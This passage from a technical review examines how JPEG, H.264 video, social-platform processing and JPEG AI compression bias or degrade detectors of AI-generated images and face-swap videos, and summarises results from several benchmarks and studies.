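The simplest remedy is to give real and fake images the same compression. Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) saved all of GenImage's fakes at a JPEG quality factor of 96 before testing in *Where Detectors Fail*, as PRL's evaluation did. This makes the test fairer but does not repair a detector that has already learned to use compression as a shortcut. The match is also approximate, because not every ImageNet photograph has a quality factor of 96.

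Saving both classes at a new quality factor can still leave a difference between them, because the photographs have then been compressed twice and the fakes once. Double compression can leave gaps or peaks in the photographs' coefficient histograms that the fakes' histograms lack. Grommelt and colleagues point out that random JPEG compression during training has the same drawback. Saving at a lower quality hides more of the earlier compression but also removes more of the genuine evidence that an image is fake.

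Testers can instead avoid JPEG. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports AUC separately for test sets with compressed photographs and those with uncompressed ones. In the uncompressed sets, neither class has JPEG traces, so a detector cannot use them to tell the classes apart.

*A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2026) still uses JPEG photographs and PNG fakes in its main experiments. As a control, the paper reports a detector retrained on PNG images only, which performed well on PNG test images and on copies saved at QF 95 and QF 75. This is good evidence that the method works without the format cue, but the detector in the main experiments may have relied on it.

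Without such a check, a result can be impossible to interpret. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) combined five scores from three detectors, including AIDE. The combination reached an AUC of 0.990 on 2,000 face images but 0.411 on 80 screenshots. The 95% confidence interval for the screenshots is 0.273 to 0.547, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The face images were all JPEGs. Singh and colleagues sampled 250 per class and found that all the real photographs shared one set of quantisation tables and all the fakes shared another. The table entries summed to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the fakes, the same totals as libjpeg's brightness and colour tables at QF 92 and QF 98. A program could therefore have separated the classes from the file headers alone.

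The screenshots did not have this difference between the classes. The detectors may have failed on them because a compression cue was missing, or because screenshots differ from face images in subject and type of generator. Singh and colleagues could not tell which. They note that finding out would require saving both classes of face images in the same way and scoring them again, which they had not done.

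One of their three detectors saves every input at QF 100 to guard against compression cues. This probably removes little of the difference, because every quantization step at QF 100 is 1, so a coefficient that was a multiple of 16 after a save at QF 92 stays close to a multiple of 16.

### Matched image pairs

Another approach is to make each training fake from a real photograph, so that the two share their subject, size and, ideally, their compression history. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion make this easy because they create an image in a compact internal form, which a decoder then turns into pixels. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Sundara Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) passed 179,257 photographs through such a model's encoder and decoder, skipping the generation step. The copies look almost identical to the originals but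 contain the decoder's traces. Since every image from the model goes through the decoder, a detector trained on these pairs can also recognise fully generated images.

The pairs still differ in compression. In *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found that the copies contain more high-frequency detail than the photographs, probably because JPEG had removed that detail from the photographs and the decoder added new detail. A detector can then learn to treat rich fine detail as a sign of a fake. SAFE, a detector that uses frequencies, caught 93% of such copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a small part of the highest frequencies. Chen and colleagues think the drop is too large to come from lost information alone. However, the decoder may leave traces in the same frequencies, so this test does not show whether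 SAFE had learned the compression difference.

*Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (Duan, 2025) gives clearer evidence from an experiment that deliberately mismatched the compression history. Duan trained one detector on photographs and their copies, and another on JPEG-compressed photographs paired with copies made before the compression. The table shows the percentage of images each detector labelled correctly.

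| Training photographs | Photographs | Photographs after JPEG | Fakes | Fakes after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 92.1 | 97.5 | 99.3 | 3.2 |
| JPEG-compressed | 26.6 | 83.1 | 100 | 21 |

Both detectors missed most of the compressed fakes, so results for fakes alone would not show which one had learned the shortcut. The results for photographs identify the second detector, which labelled nearly three quarters of the uncompressed photographs as fake.

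Chen and colleagues' remedy, Dual Data Alignment (DDA), replaces the high frequencies of each copy with those of the original photograph, so that both have lost the same detail. It then blends the copy with the photograph in a random proportion:

x_mix = r × x_real + (1 − r) × x_copy

Here r is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum. On GenImage with the fakes saved at QF 96, the same network reached a balanced accuracy of 95.5% with DDA and 86.2% with plain copies. The gain comes from both steps together, so it does not measure the effect of aligning frequencies alone. DDA also discards any genuine traces in the high frequencies that it replaces. The detector did worse on heavily processed images, scoring 74.3% on Chameleon, a collection of images from the internet.

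A detector trained on matched pairs also works best on images from the decoder that made those pairs. When trained on copies from one version of Stable Diffusion, Duan's detector caught 97.3% of that model's images, but only 16.8% of those from the later SDXL and 35.3% of those from FLUX. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) proposes widening the range of traces by adding fakes made with a different type of network, one that enlarges images.

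### B-Free

For B-Free, Guillaro and colleagues gave photographs to Stable Diffusion 2.1's inpainting model, which normally fills in a marked region, without marking a region. The model regenerated each whole picture with the same content. Unlike a plain copy, this version has also gone through the generation step, and it differs from the photograph at lower frequencies too. They also added versions in which the model had replaced an object, some with the original background restored. The full set contains 51,517 photographs and 309,102 fakes.

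One study trained versions of the same network on several kinds of fakes and tested them on ten sets of images from recent generators and social networks. Training always included random blur and JPEG compression.

| Training fakes | AUC | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from descriptions of the photographs | 93.5 | 61.9 |
| Copies made by the encoder and decoder | 94.6 | 80.7 |
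| Regenerated photographs | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| Regenerated photographs and replaced objects | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| The same, with more varied objects and distortions | 99.3 | 96.4 |

AUC barely changes between the first two rows, but balanced accuracy rises by 19 points. The detector trained on unmatched fakes already ranked images well, but many of its scores fell on the wrong side of the 0.5 threshold. Random blur and JPEG compression had not fixed this. The rows differ in subject matter as well as processing, so the table does not isolate the effect of compression.

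Chen and colleagues object that B-Free matches the subjects of real and fake images but not their file formats, so it could still learn a JPEG shortcut. The BIAS-ID results suggest that the shortcut is small in practice, since B-Free had the lowest overall ATS of the six detectors under JPEG. Its scores shifted more on the second pair of image sets, especially for fakes, and rotating an image also changed them. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on future generators that create images completely differently from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

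## Compression of manipulated video

A face-swap detector usually receives frames decoded from a compressed file, not the swapping software's original output. Most tests of video detectors use the H.264 codec (compression method), also called AVC. Like JPEG, H.264 transforms blocks of pixels and rounds the coefficients, but it also predicts most of the picture beforehand, rounds some areas more coarsely than others, and smooths the result.

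### How H.264 differs from JPEG

An H.264 encoder divides each frame into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and predicts each one. In a keyframe, which must be decodable without any other frame, it predicts from neighbouring pixels it has already processed. In the frames between keyframes, it usually finds a similar patch in another frame and stores how far the patch has moved. It then transforms and quantises only the difference between the true pixels and the prediction. If the difference is small, the encoder often stores no coefficients, and the decoder copies the predicted patch.

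Compression can therefore affect the same trace differently in different parts of a clip. In a still background, the encoder can copy a pattern that survives in the keyframe into dozens of later frames. On a moving mouth, some of the texture in each frame is left over from earlier frames. Some detectors look for small flickers between frames as evidence of a face swap. The encoder discards flickers too small to survive rounding, which makes neighbouring frames more alike.

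H.264 sets the strength of quantisation with a quantisation parameter (QP) from 0 to 51, which the encoder can change for every 16 by 16 pixel square, whereas JPEG applies one quantisation table to a whole channel. The quantisation step doubles each time QP rises by 6. With the default settings of x264, a widely used open-source encoder, every frequency in a block has the same step, unlike in JPEG.

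H.264 transforms blocks of 4 by 4 or 8 by 8 values. In a 4 by 4 block with a flat prediction, for example, the largest coefficient of the ±2 checkerboard from the earlier sections is 7.2. The table assumes ordinary rounding, but real encoders often round borderline values down to save space, so some of the losses would start at lighter compression.

| QP | Step | 7.2 comes back as | Weakest checkerboard that survives |
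|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 5 | ±0.7 |
| 23 | 9 | 9 | ±1.3 |
| 28 | 16 | 0 | ±2.3 |
| 40 | 64 | 0 | ±8.9 |

Most people who compress video choose a constant rate factor (CRF) instead of setting QP directly, and the encoder varies QP to keep the perceived quality roughly constant. It uses smaller steps in frames it will use to predict others, and larger steps in busy areas and fast motion, where viewers notice loss less. In x264, CRF runs from 0 to 51 with a default of 23, and adding 6 roughly halves the file size. A higher CRF means more loss, the opposite of JPEG's quality factor, and x264 is lossless at CRF 0 for ordinary 8-bit video. Because QP varies, two clips saved at CRF 40 may have lost quite different amounts of detail.

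H.264 also smooths block edges with a deblocking filter. The filter compares the pixels on either side of each edge and, if the jump is small enough to be a probable compression error, blends up to three pixels on each side. It leaves larger jumps alone, since they are probably real edges. The limit on the jump rises with QP, from 10 grey levels at QP 23 to 80 at QP 40. The encoder predicts later frames from the smoothed version, so the smoothing carries forward through the clip. Video frames are therefore both smoothed and quantised before they reach a detector, like an image blurred before JPEG compression, but in video the two steps alternate from frame to frame.

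Many training pipelines imitate video compression by applying random JPEG compression to single frames, because it is quick and needs no video encoder. This differs from H.264 compression in three ways. JPEG errors stay on a fixed grid as a face moves, whereas H.264 carries errors from earlier frames along with the face. JPEG also compresses every frame the same way, whereas H.264 treats keyframes differently from the frames that follow. Finally, JPEG keeps the sharp block edges that H.264 would have smoothed, so a detector can learn to rely on, or to ignore, a grid that is much fainter in real video.

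### FaceForensics++ and the c23 and c40 convention

Most research on compressed face swaps uses the dataset and benchmark from *FaceForensics++* (Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2019). According to *Deep Face Forgery Detection* (2020), the dataset has 1,000 YouTube videos and 4,000 fakes, made by applying four face-manipulation methods to each original. The official split assigns 720 originals to training and 140 each to validation and testing.

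Every video comes in three versions, called raw, c23 and c40. The c23 and c40 versions are H.264 copies at CRF 23 and CRF 40, and some papers call the raw version c0. "Raw" means only that the dataset's makers added no lossy compression. The original videos came from YouTube, which compresses uploads, so they had already been compressed before anyone altered them.

*Complement Face Forensic Detection and Localization with FacialLandmarks* (2019) reports results on an early version of the dataset, which had three manipulation methods. Its network, which also received the positions of facial features, reached 96.58% accuracy on raw video, 94.85% at c23 and 89.33% at c40. XceptionNet, a general-purpose image network that became the standard baseline, reached 85.49% at c40. If the test set kept the dataset's mix of three fakes to each original, a detector that called everything fake would have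 scored 75%, and at c40 the two networks would have beaten it by only about 14 and 10 points. Rössler and colleagues reported that a detector with specialised knowledge of faces clearly outperformed human observers, even under strong compression.

Later studies combine the three versions in different ways. *Assessment Framework for Deepfake Detection in Real-world Situations* (2023) trains on raw, c23, c40 or all three, but starts its final assessment only from uncompressed video. A score "on FaceForensics++" means little unless the study gives the compression level of both the training and test videos.

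### From c23 to c40

*A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (Aliyev and Rustamov, 2026) reports the most carefully controlled recent measurements. Aliyev and Rustamov rebuilt three published detectors, trained each only on c23 video, and tested them on the official test videos (140 real and 560 fake) at both compression levels. They averaged each detector's scores over 32 frames per video before computing AUC. One point of AUC is 0.01.

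| Detector | What it uses | AUC at c40 | Points lost from c23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | Pixels, with a general image network | 0.866 | 12.8 |
| F3-Net | Frequency bands from the DCT | 0.860 | 13.2 |
| FreqNet | High-frequency features | 0.768 | 21.9 |

All three had an AUC of about 0.99 at c23, so testing only at that level would have made them look nearly perfect and nearly equal. FreqNet lost the most, as expected of a detector built on high frequencies, but it was also the only one that started from random weights instead of weights pretrained on ImageNet, which may explain part of the gap. Aliyev and Rustamov rebuilt only one branch of F3-Net, so these figures apply to their versions and can't be used to rank the original methods.

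Much of the loss came from a mismatch in compression between training and test videos, not from destroyed evidence. Aliyev and Rustamov made additional H.264 copies of the training videos at CRF 28, 32 and 36, and trained on these together with the raw, c23 and c40 versions. This raised Xception's AUC at c40 to 0.968. EfficientNet-B0, which has about a fifth as many weights as Xception, gained 9.75 points at c40 over a copy trained only at c23.

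EfficientNet-B0 kept 88% of its gain (95% interval, 75% to 103%) when its training set left out c40 and included nothing coarser than CRF 36. In a separate comparison that pooled H.264 and JPEG training, adding the c40 level, or JPEG of matching quality, raised AUC by 1.88 points. Training near the test level recovers most of the loss, and training at the test level probably recovers a little more.

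### Training on real H.264 or on JPEG

The same study tested JPEG as a substitute for video compression. Aliyev and Rustamov took the uncompressed frames and, for each H.264 level, chose a JPEG quality that gave the same average PSNR over the face crops. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures how far a compressed picture is from the original:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. Reaching a PSNR similar to that of H.264 at c40 required JPEG at QF 10, which gave 30.61 decibels against 30.76 for H.264. Both correspond to a typical error of about 7 grey levels per pixel.

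They trained EfficientNet-B0 on one of two kinds of compressed copy, with three runs per setting, and tested every network on real H.264 video at c40. The networks trained on H.264 scored 7.48 AUC points higher than those trained on the other kind (95% interval 5.12 to 9.94), averaged over training sets with and without the heaviest compression level. An earlier, looser comparison using Xception found nearly the same gap, 0.963 against 0.890, but ran each condition only once.

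Two kinds of compression with the same average error can evidently affect a detector differently. At QF 10, the brightness steps in libjpeg range from 50 for some low frequencies to the maximum of 255 for the finest patterns. An H.264 block at QP 40 has a step of 64 at every frequency under the default settings. The JPEG copies therefore keep very little fine detail, and a network trained on them can't learn to use whatever H.264 leaves. PSNR also varied more between face crops for H.264, with a standard deviation of 2.01 decibels against 0.79 for JPEG, so JPEG at one quality factor misses both the mildest and the worst cases.

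Aliyev and Rustamov describe this as a comparison of two ways of making training data, not of codecs in isolation. The face crops in the two sets differed in position by 1.35 pixels on average at c40, and nobody measured the effect of that shift. The test videos were all H.264, so the JPEG-trained networks were also tested on a kind of compression they had not been trained on. The experiment was designed to measure the effect of that mismatch, but the mismatch also means the result would not carry over to a detector meant for still images.

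The benefit of training on several compression levels was also confined to familiar footage. On DeepFakeDetection (DFD), whose videos were recorded and processed similarly to those in FaceForensics++, the networks in the study lost 13 to 19 points between c23 and c40, compared with 2 to 5 points on FaceForensics++. On 1,000 videos from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, EfficientNet-B0 scored 11.68 points lower with multi-level training than with c23 alone. This last analysis was exploratory, but the interval for the drop, 8.57 to 14.98 points, is well above zero. Testing only on FaceForensics++, where the curve was flat, would have made the network seem robust to compression in general.

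### A frequency detector that added nothing measurable

The study mainly aimed to test a design that combines several popular remedies for compression. The detector, CAFRL, joins an EfficientNet-B0 image network with two frequency streams. One uses the DCT of 8 by 8 blocks, and the other uses the phase of the image's Fourier transform, which describes each wave pattern's position, not its strength. Another component estimates how heavily the video was compressed and reweights the frequency bands accordingly. During training, an extra loss penalises frequency features that reveal the compression level.

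Before running the comparison, Aliyev and Rustamov recorded in their code repository that they would abandon the planned follow-up experiments unless CAFRL beat the strongest comparable baseline at c40. CAFRL scored 0.9224, while plain EfficientNet-B0, with a third as many weights and the same training videos, scored 0.9590.

They then found eight faults in their own experiment, four of which had put the frequency method at a disadvantage. One auxiliary loss was 40 to 120 times as large as the classification loss when compressed video entered the training. The pretrained image network inside CAFRL had a learning rate one-twentieth of the baseline's. When they trained the same components with the baseline's procedure and without the extra losses, the score rose to 0.9586, practically equal to that of plain EfficientNet-B0. When they undid the changes one at a time, only the learning rate made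 much difference. Restoring its old value lowered the score by 4.07 points, and by about 3 points in two repeat runs.

The study counts as a negative result. Its hypothesis was that frequency streams would improve an ordinary image network already trained on several compression levels. Over three runs of each, the average difference was −0.02 points, with an interval from −1.05 to +1.12. A second version, which gave the frequency stream a more direct route to the output, scored 0.53 points higher, but the interval again included zero. Restoring the penalty on compression-revealing features also made no detectable difference.

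The frequency stream of the second version reached an AUC of 85.27 out of 100 at c40 when used alone, so some evidence survives there, and the result does not show that frequency features cannot help. Either the image network had already found the same evidence or the combined network failed to use the stream, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Gains smaller than about 1.5 points would probably have gone unnoticed. Aliyev and Rustamov also never tuned the training procedure for the frequency side. They computed the frequencies from decoded face crops after rotating and resizing them, so the codec's blocks no longer lined up with the blocks they analysed. They did not test a detector that reads the coefficients stored in the file, as CAT-Net does for JPEG.

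The study's other limits also apply to the codec findings. All the fakes come from face-manipulation methods of 2019 and 2020, and none from diffusion models. Each file was encoded once at a fixed CRF, so the results do not cover repeated compression or the processing chains of social platforms. The image networks were small by current standards. The researchers stored the rules they had fixed in advance in their own repository rather than an outside registry, so there is only their word for when the rules were set.

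### Fully generated people in SynthForensics

*SynthForensics* (Leotta, Sambataro and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark whose fakes are entirely generated. It has 20,445 videos of people from eight open-source generators, seven of which also animate a still photograph. Leotta and colleagues described each of 1,363 real videos from FaceForensics++ and DFD and used the descriptions as prompts, so every real video has generated counterparts with a similar scene.

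Each video comes in four versions. Besides the generator's own output, there is a Canonical version, an H.264 copy at CRF 0 with the same pixel format and colour settings for every generator. Leotta and colleagues then compressed the Canonical version at CRF 23 and CRF 40. They encoded the real videos the same way to help prevent detectors from using compression differences to tell real from fake. Average AUC differed by at most one point between the generator's output and the Canonical version, so the detectors were probably not relying on the generators' file formats.

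They ran 15 published detectors without retraining them, 12 designed for manipulated faces and three for generated video. On the videos paired with FaceForensics++, average AUC fell from 68.4 out of 100 on the raw output to 62.7 at CRF 23 and 45.4 at CRF 40. The table gives the four best detectors on the raw output and the three designed for generated video.

| Detector | Designed for | Raw | CRF 23 | CRF 40 |
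|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFD-FCG | Faces | 86.6 | 80.6 | 54.5 |
| GenConViT | Faces | 83.6 | 76.4 | 50.6 |
| GenD | Faces | 82.3 | 72.3 | 42.4 |
| RECCE | Faces | 79.5 | 71.3 | 40.5 |
| NSG-VD | Generated video | 59.0 | 57.0 | 64.5 |
| MM-Det | Generated video | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.9 |
| D3 | Generated video | 48.9 | 52.2 | 55.5 |

At CRF 40, NSG-VD moved from eleventh place to first and D3 from fourteenth to second. Leotta and colleagues explain that the strongest detectors on clean video depend on fine generation artefacts that quantisation destroys, while the weakest respond to coarser cues that survive compression or are created by it. Results on clean video were therefore a poor guide to choosing a detector for heavily compressed clips. The new leaders still perform poorly. D3 and MM-Det are close to guessing at every compression level, and an AUC of 64.5 is too low for most uses.

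Eight of the twelve face detectors ended with an AUC below 45, which means they tended to rank real videos as more likely fake than the generated ones. Lost evidence alone would only pull AUC towards 50. One possible reason is that the real clips had already been through YouTube's compression, so another heavy encoding left them with different errors from the generated clips, and the detectors scored those errors as signs of forgery. Leotta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

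The choice of real videos affected the outcome too. The ranking also reversed on a set that mixed generated clips with real celebrity footage, where average AUC fell from 63.0 to 50.5. It did not reverse on clips paired with DFD's laboratory recordings, where the average fell only from 68.9 to 61.1 and face detectors still held the top places at CRF 40.

Further training on SynthForensics greatly improved the face detectors, with seven of nine scoring at least 96 on the raw clips paired with FaceForensics++. Leotta and colleagues tested the retrained detectors only on raw clips, so their results don't show whether the gain holds at CRF 40.

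### Mild compression

Most people never watch video compressed as heavily as CRF 40. In *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the milder settings of CRF 18, 23 and 28. Their detector passes a video through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, and classifies the differences between the original and rebuilt frames. They re-encoded real and generated videos identically at each setting and tested the detector without retraining it. The figures are average AUC out of 100.

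| Test set | No added compression | CRF 18 | CRF 23 | CRF 28 | JPEG on each frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeParts | 97.35 | 96.93 | 97.06 | 96.95 | 98.00 |
| HRFVideo | 94.50 | 94.05 | 93.48 | 92.76 | 95.32 |

AUC barely moved on FakeParts but fell steadily, though modestly, by 1.74 points on HRFVideo, which contains realistic clips from newer generators. Average precision, which depends more on how many real videos rank among the top fakes, fell further on HRFVideo, from 83.47 to 78.71. The FakeParts results also varied by generator. At CRF 28, AUC fell from 96.77 to 94.91 on Google's Veo 2 but rose slightly on CogVideoX.

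Compressing single frames with JPEG raised the average on both sets, but H.264 video compression lowered the detector's scores on HRFVideo. Testing with JPEG instead of H.264 would therefore have wrongly suggested that compression helps this detector. The detector samples only two frames per second and shrinks large frames before analysing them, which may explain part of its stability. The test included nothing above CRF 28, so a collapse like those at CRF 40 remains possible.

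### Emulating a social platform

Fixed CRF levels are still a simplification, since platforms resize videos and choose their own compression settings. Uploading a whole dataset to find out what a platform does is slow, and many platforms limit automated uploads. *Bridging the Gap* (Montibeller, Shullani and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to copy a platform's processing from a small sample.

They upload a set of videos, download the shared versions and compare each pair. The output resolution, frame rate and codec can be read directly from the downloaded file. The CRF cannot, so they search for it. They re-encode the original at the platform's resolution with CRF 21, then 22, and so on up to 50, and stop at the first setting whose bitrate (the amount of data per second) is no higher than that of the shared file:

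ĉ = min { c from 21 to 50 : B(E(v, ρ, c)) ≤ B(s) }

Here v is the original, s the shared version, ρ the platform's output resolution, E the encoder and B the bitrate. If the shared file uses 1,000 kilobits per second, and the re-encoded original uses 1,120 at CRF 27 and 990 at CRF 28, the estimated CRF is 28.

To process a new video, the emulator finds the closest resolution in the sample and resizes the video to the corresponding output size. It then encodes the video at the average of the CRF estimates for that size. It uses an average because a platform's compression depends on content, so estimates for videos with much texture or motion can differ considerably from those for plain ones. To check how many videos the average needs, Montibeller and colleagues drew random subsets from 54 clips at 1280 by 720 pixels. The estimate stabilized at about 30 videos, which they recommend as the minimum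 for each resolution.

The main test used FaceForensics++ videos that other researchers had shared on Facebook and YouTube in 2021. Montibeller and colleagues trained four image networks on unshared videos, separately for each of five manipulation methods. They then trained the networks further on either shared videos or emulated ones, and tested every version on shared videos. On Facebook, the networks trained only on unshared videos recognised real videos about as well as the others but missed many more fakes. Further training on emulated videos improved the detection of fakes about as much as further training on shared ones.

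The results on YouTube followed the same pattern with one exception. For NeuralTextures, a method that alters facial expressions, networks trained on emulated clips detected fewer fakes than those trained on shared clips, but correctly identified more real videos. Montibeller and colleagues suspect that the fixed threshold of 0.5 caused this difference. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not report AUC, which would have helped to test it.

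They repeated the experiment with videos they shared themselves in 2025. Emulation worked well for BlueSky, where they could upload all 140 validation videos of each class. It was less consistent for YouTube and Facebook, where upload limits restricted them to 50 videos per class. This left at most 26 videos for any resolution, fewer than the minimum they recommend.

Emulated clips therefore seem like a reasonable substitute for real uploads in training when the sample is large enough. Their value as test material is less certain, because the method matches only bitrate and size, and two encoders can reach the same bitrate with different errors. The experiments also include no comparison with networks fine-tuned on ordinary H.264 copies at several CRF levels. Such copies helped considerably in the experiments of Aliyev and Rustamov, so some of the improvement may come from training on any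 realistic video compression rather than from matching a particular platform.

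## Repeated compression, newer codecs and mixed distortions

Most compression tests save each image once, at a known quality factor. An image on a social network has usually gone through several operations, often on more than one platform, and the platforms do not publish the details of these operations. According to *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025), the typical sequence within one platform is format conversion, resizing, enhancement and a final JPEG save.

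### What a platform does to an image

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Image Forgery Detection over Online Social Network Shared Images*, describe Facebook's processing as far as outsiders had worked it out. Facebook shrank images larger than 2,048 pixels, applied enhancement filters to selected blocks, and saved the result as a JPEG with a quality factor that depended on the content. The quality factor ranged from 71 to 95 in the shared images they analysed. The filters adapt to each image, so nobody outside the company can reproduce them exactly. Platforms also change their processing often.

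Resizing alone can remove a trace. Suppose a platform halves an image's width and height by averaging each 2 by 2 square of pixels. Every square of the ±2 checkerboard contains two high and two low pixels, so averaging cancels the pattern before JPEG compression, whatever the quality factor.

The order of repeated saves also matters. A single save at QF 85, which uses a quantization step of 30, rounds the checkerboard's main coefficient from 13.1 to zero. Saving first at QF 90 changes the coefficient to 20, and saving again at QF 85 rounds it up to 30, which exaggerates the pattern. In the opposite order, the save at QF 85 removes the pattern and the save at QF 90 cannot restore it. Tests that use only single saves cannot predict either result.

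Sharing an edited photograph also affects methods that compare its regions. VidalMata and colleagues point out that resizing the whole image destroys the pattern left by the camera's colour interpolation, and that filtering after a splice weakens differences in noise between the regions.

Researchers can test a platform directly by uploading images and downloading the results, but small choices in this procedure can affect the findings. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), which studies how to identify the generator that made an image, passed images through Facebook, Telegram and WeChat at default settings. On WeChat, the researchers pasted images into a chat instead of using the app's separate "File" and "Original" modes, so their WeChat results apply only to ordinary image messages. For video, Montibeller and colleagues replaced most of the uploading and downloading with emulation.

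### Edited images on Facebook, Weibo and WeChat

Wu and colleagues uploaded four standard sets of edited images to Facebook, Weibo and WeChat, producing 5,232 shared forgeries. They measured how well several methods marked the edited pixels before and after sharing. The table gives pixel-level F1, averaged over the four sets. The last two rows show the same network with and without their training method.

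| Detector | Not shared | Facebook | Weibo | WeChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Net | 0.230 | 0.102 | 0.087 | 0.113 |
| ForSim | 0.362 | 0.276 | 0.257 | 0.258 |
| DFCN | 0.322 | 0.278 | 0.267 | 0.269 |
| Ordinary training | 0.388 | 0.331 | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| Training with modelled noise | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.463 | 0.446 |

Their training method adds two kinds of noise to the training images. The first imitates the changes Facebook makes to shared pictures. A network learned these changes from about 1,300 pairs of images, before and after sharing, and its built-in JPEG step used quality factors from 71 to 95. The second stands in for processing that nobody has modelled, and consists of small pixel changes in whichever direction most increases the detector's error.

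On images from Facebook, the noise imitating Facebook raised F1 from 0.331 to 0.377, the other kind of noise raised it to 0.417, and both together raised it to 0.488. Imitating the platform therefore helped less than the other noise, even on that platform's images. The method also raised F1 by 0.108 on images that had not been shared, so part of the gain comes from better detection in general. It also helped on images from Weibo and WeChat, which compress more heavily, although the training used no images from either.

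All the test images contained edits, so these scores leave out false alarms on untouched photographs that someone has shared.

### Two to six rounds of sharing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, built RRDataset to test AI-generated image detectors after repeated sharing. It contains 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, many of them showing wars, disasters, politics or medicine. The researchers shared every image two to six times, 4.1 on average, over eight platforms including WhatsApp, X, Instagram and Telegram. They also made a re-digitised version of each image by scanning a print or by photographing a print, screen or projection.

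They trained 17 detectors on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and then trained them further on part of RRDataset, except for one that kept its published weights because its training code was not public. The table gives the percentage of images that each of seven detectors labelled correctly.

| Detector | Fakes, original | Fakes, shared | Fakes, re-digitised | Real, original | Real, shared |
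|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| NPR | 49.2 | 28.1 | 38.7 | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| Fusing | 87.2 | 7.4 | 30.8 | 92.5 | 99.0 |
| Freq-Net | 76.1 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 82.2 | 98.6 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 88.2 | 98.9 |

After the images were shared, 14 of the 17 detectors caught a smaller proportion of fakes. SAFE, which had been the best at catching fakes before sharing, labelled almost every shared image real, so its balanced accuracy fell from 93% to 50%. A compression shortcut learned from GenImage could explain some of these errors, but losing the traces that detectors rely on would produce the same pattern.

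Sharing barely affected DIRE and DRCT, which both use copies of images rebuilt by a diffusion model. But DIRE missed nearly every re-digitised fake, so a detector that withstands one kind of processing may not withstand another. AIDE was the most stable across all three versions, though it started from only 79%. In the BIAS-ID experiments, JPEG compression strongly biased the published version of AIDE towards "real". AIDE's stability here may come from its further training on RRDataset, in which case its design did not cause the earlier bias.

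The scores pool all images that went through two to six rounds, so they do not show how much damage each round adds or which platform causes the most.

Like the detectors, people missed more fakes once the images had been shared. Li and colleagues asked 192 participants to label images as real or generated. Those who saw everyday scenes recognised 65% of the original fakes but 47% of the shared ones. Those who saw war, disasters and similar subjects recognised 46% and 23%. After participants saw a few examples, recognition of shared fakes rose to 66% for everyday scenes and 42% for the other subjects, though practice may explain part of the gain.

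When several copies of an image are online, an investigator can analyze a less damaged one. Guillaro and colleagues cite evidence that the earliest copy gives the most reliable result, but upload times can be wrong or missing. They therefore estimate image quality to judge which copies offer the best evidence.

A small file size can also be a rough warning of misclassification. In the face-image test by Singh and colleagues, the combined detector misclassified 106 of 2,000 images. The median misclassified image took up 0.26 bytes per pixel, against 0.36 for the others. They attribute this to compression, because three of the five scores they combined depend on high-frequency traces. But 66 of the 106 were real photographs, and the real photographs in that set had a lower quality factor than the fakes, so they would tend to be smaller anyway. This could explain part of the difference in size.

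### How JPEG AI compresses an image

JPEG AI is an image format in which neural networks do the compression. The standards body published it in February 2025. An encoder network turns the picture into a compact grid of numbers, called a latent, which the software rounds and packs into a file. A decoder network then rebuilds the picture from the latent. Training adjusts the networks to minimise a loss of the form:

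L = D + λR

Here D measures the difference between the original and rebuilt pictures, R is the number of bits in the file, and λ sets the weight given to file size. Bits per pixel (BPP) measures compression strength, and lower values mean more loss. An uncompressed colour image uses 24 bits per pixel, so a file at 0.25 BPP is about a hundredth of the size.

The JPEG AI decoder upsamples the latent to full resolution, a step that resembles the last stage of many image generators. Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues (2024), in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?*, found that the frequency spectra of JPEG AI photographs have peaks similar to those of generated images, but weaker. The standard fixes the decoder's design, so files from different manufacturers should contain similar traces.

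Sundara Rajan and colleagues made fake training images by passing photographs through a generator's encoder and decoder. JPEG AI processes a photograph in much the same way, but the result is a real photograph that has only been compressed.

### False alarms on JPEG AI photographs

Cannas and colleagues tested seven published detectors of generated images, two of them in two versions, without retraining them. They ran each detector on the real and generated images its designers had used, compressed with JPEG AI at several rates and, for comparison, with ordinary JPEG. The table gives the error rates in per cent, averaged over the nine versions.

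| Images saved as | Real images labelled fake | Fakes labelled real |
|---|---|---|
| Original format | 11 | 28 |
| JPEG AI, 1.0 BPP | 28 | 30 |
| JPEG AI, 0.5 BPP | 39 | 27 |
| JPEG AI, 0.25 BPP | 56 | 20 |
| JPEG AI, 0.12 BPP | 72 | 14 |
| JPEG, QF 95 | 9 | 47 |
| JPEG, QF 65 | 7 | 55 |

Ordinary JPEG makes these detectors miss fakes, while JPEG AI makes them flag real photographs as fake. Heavy JPEG AI compression moves the scores of both classes towards "fake", so the error rate on fakes falls at low bit rates even though the detectors are no better at telling fakes from real photographs. Testing with ordinary JPEG at a range of quality factors would not reveal this shift.

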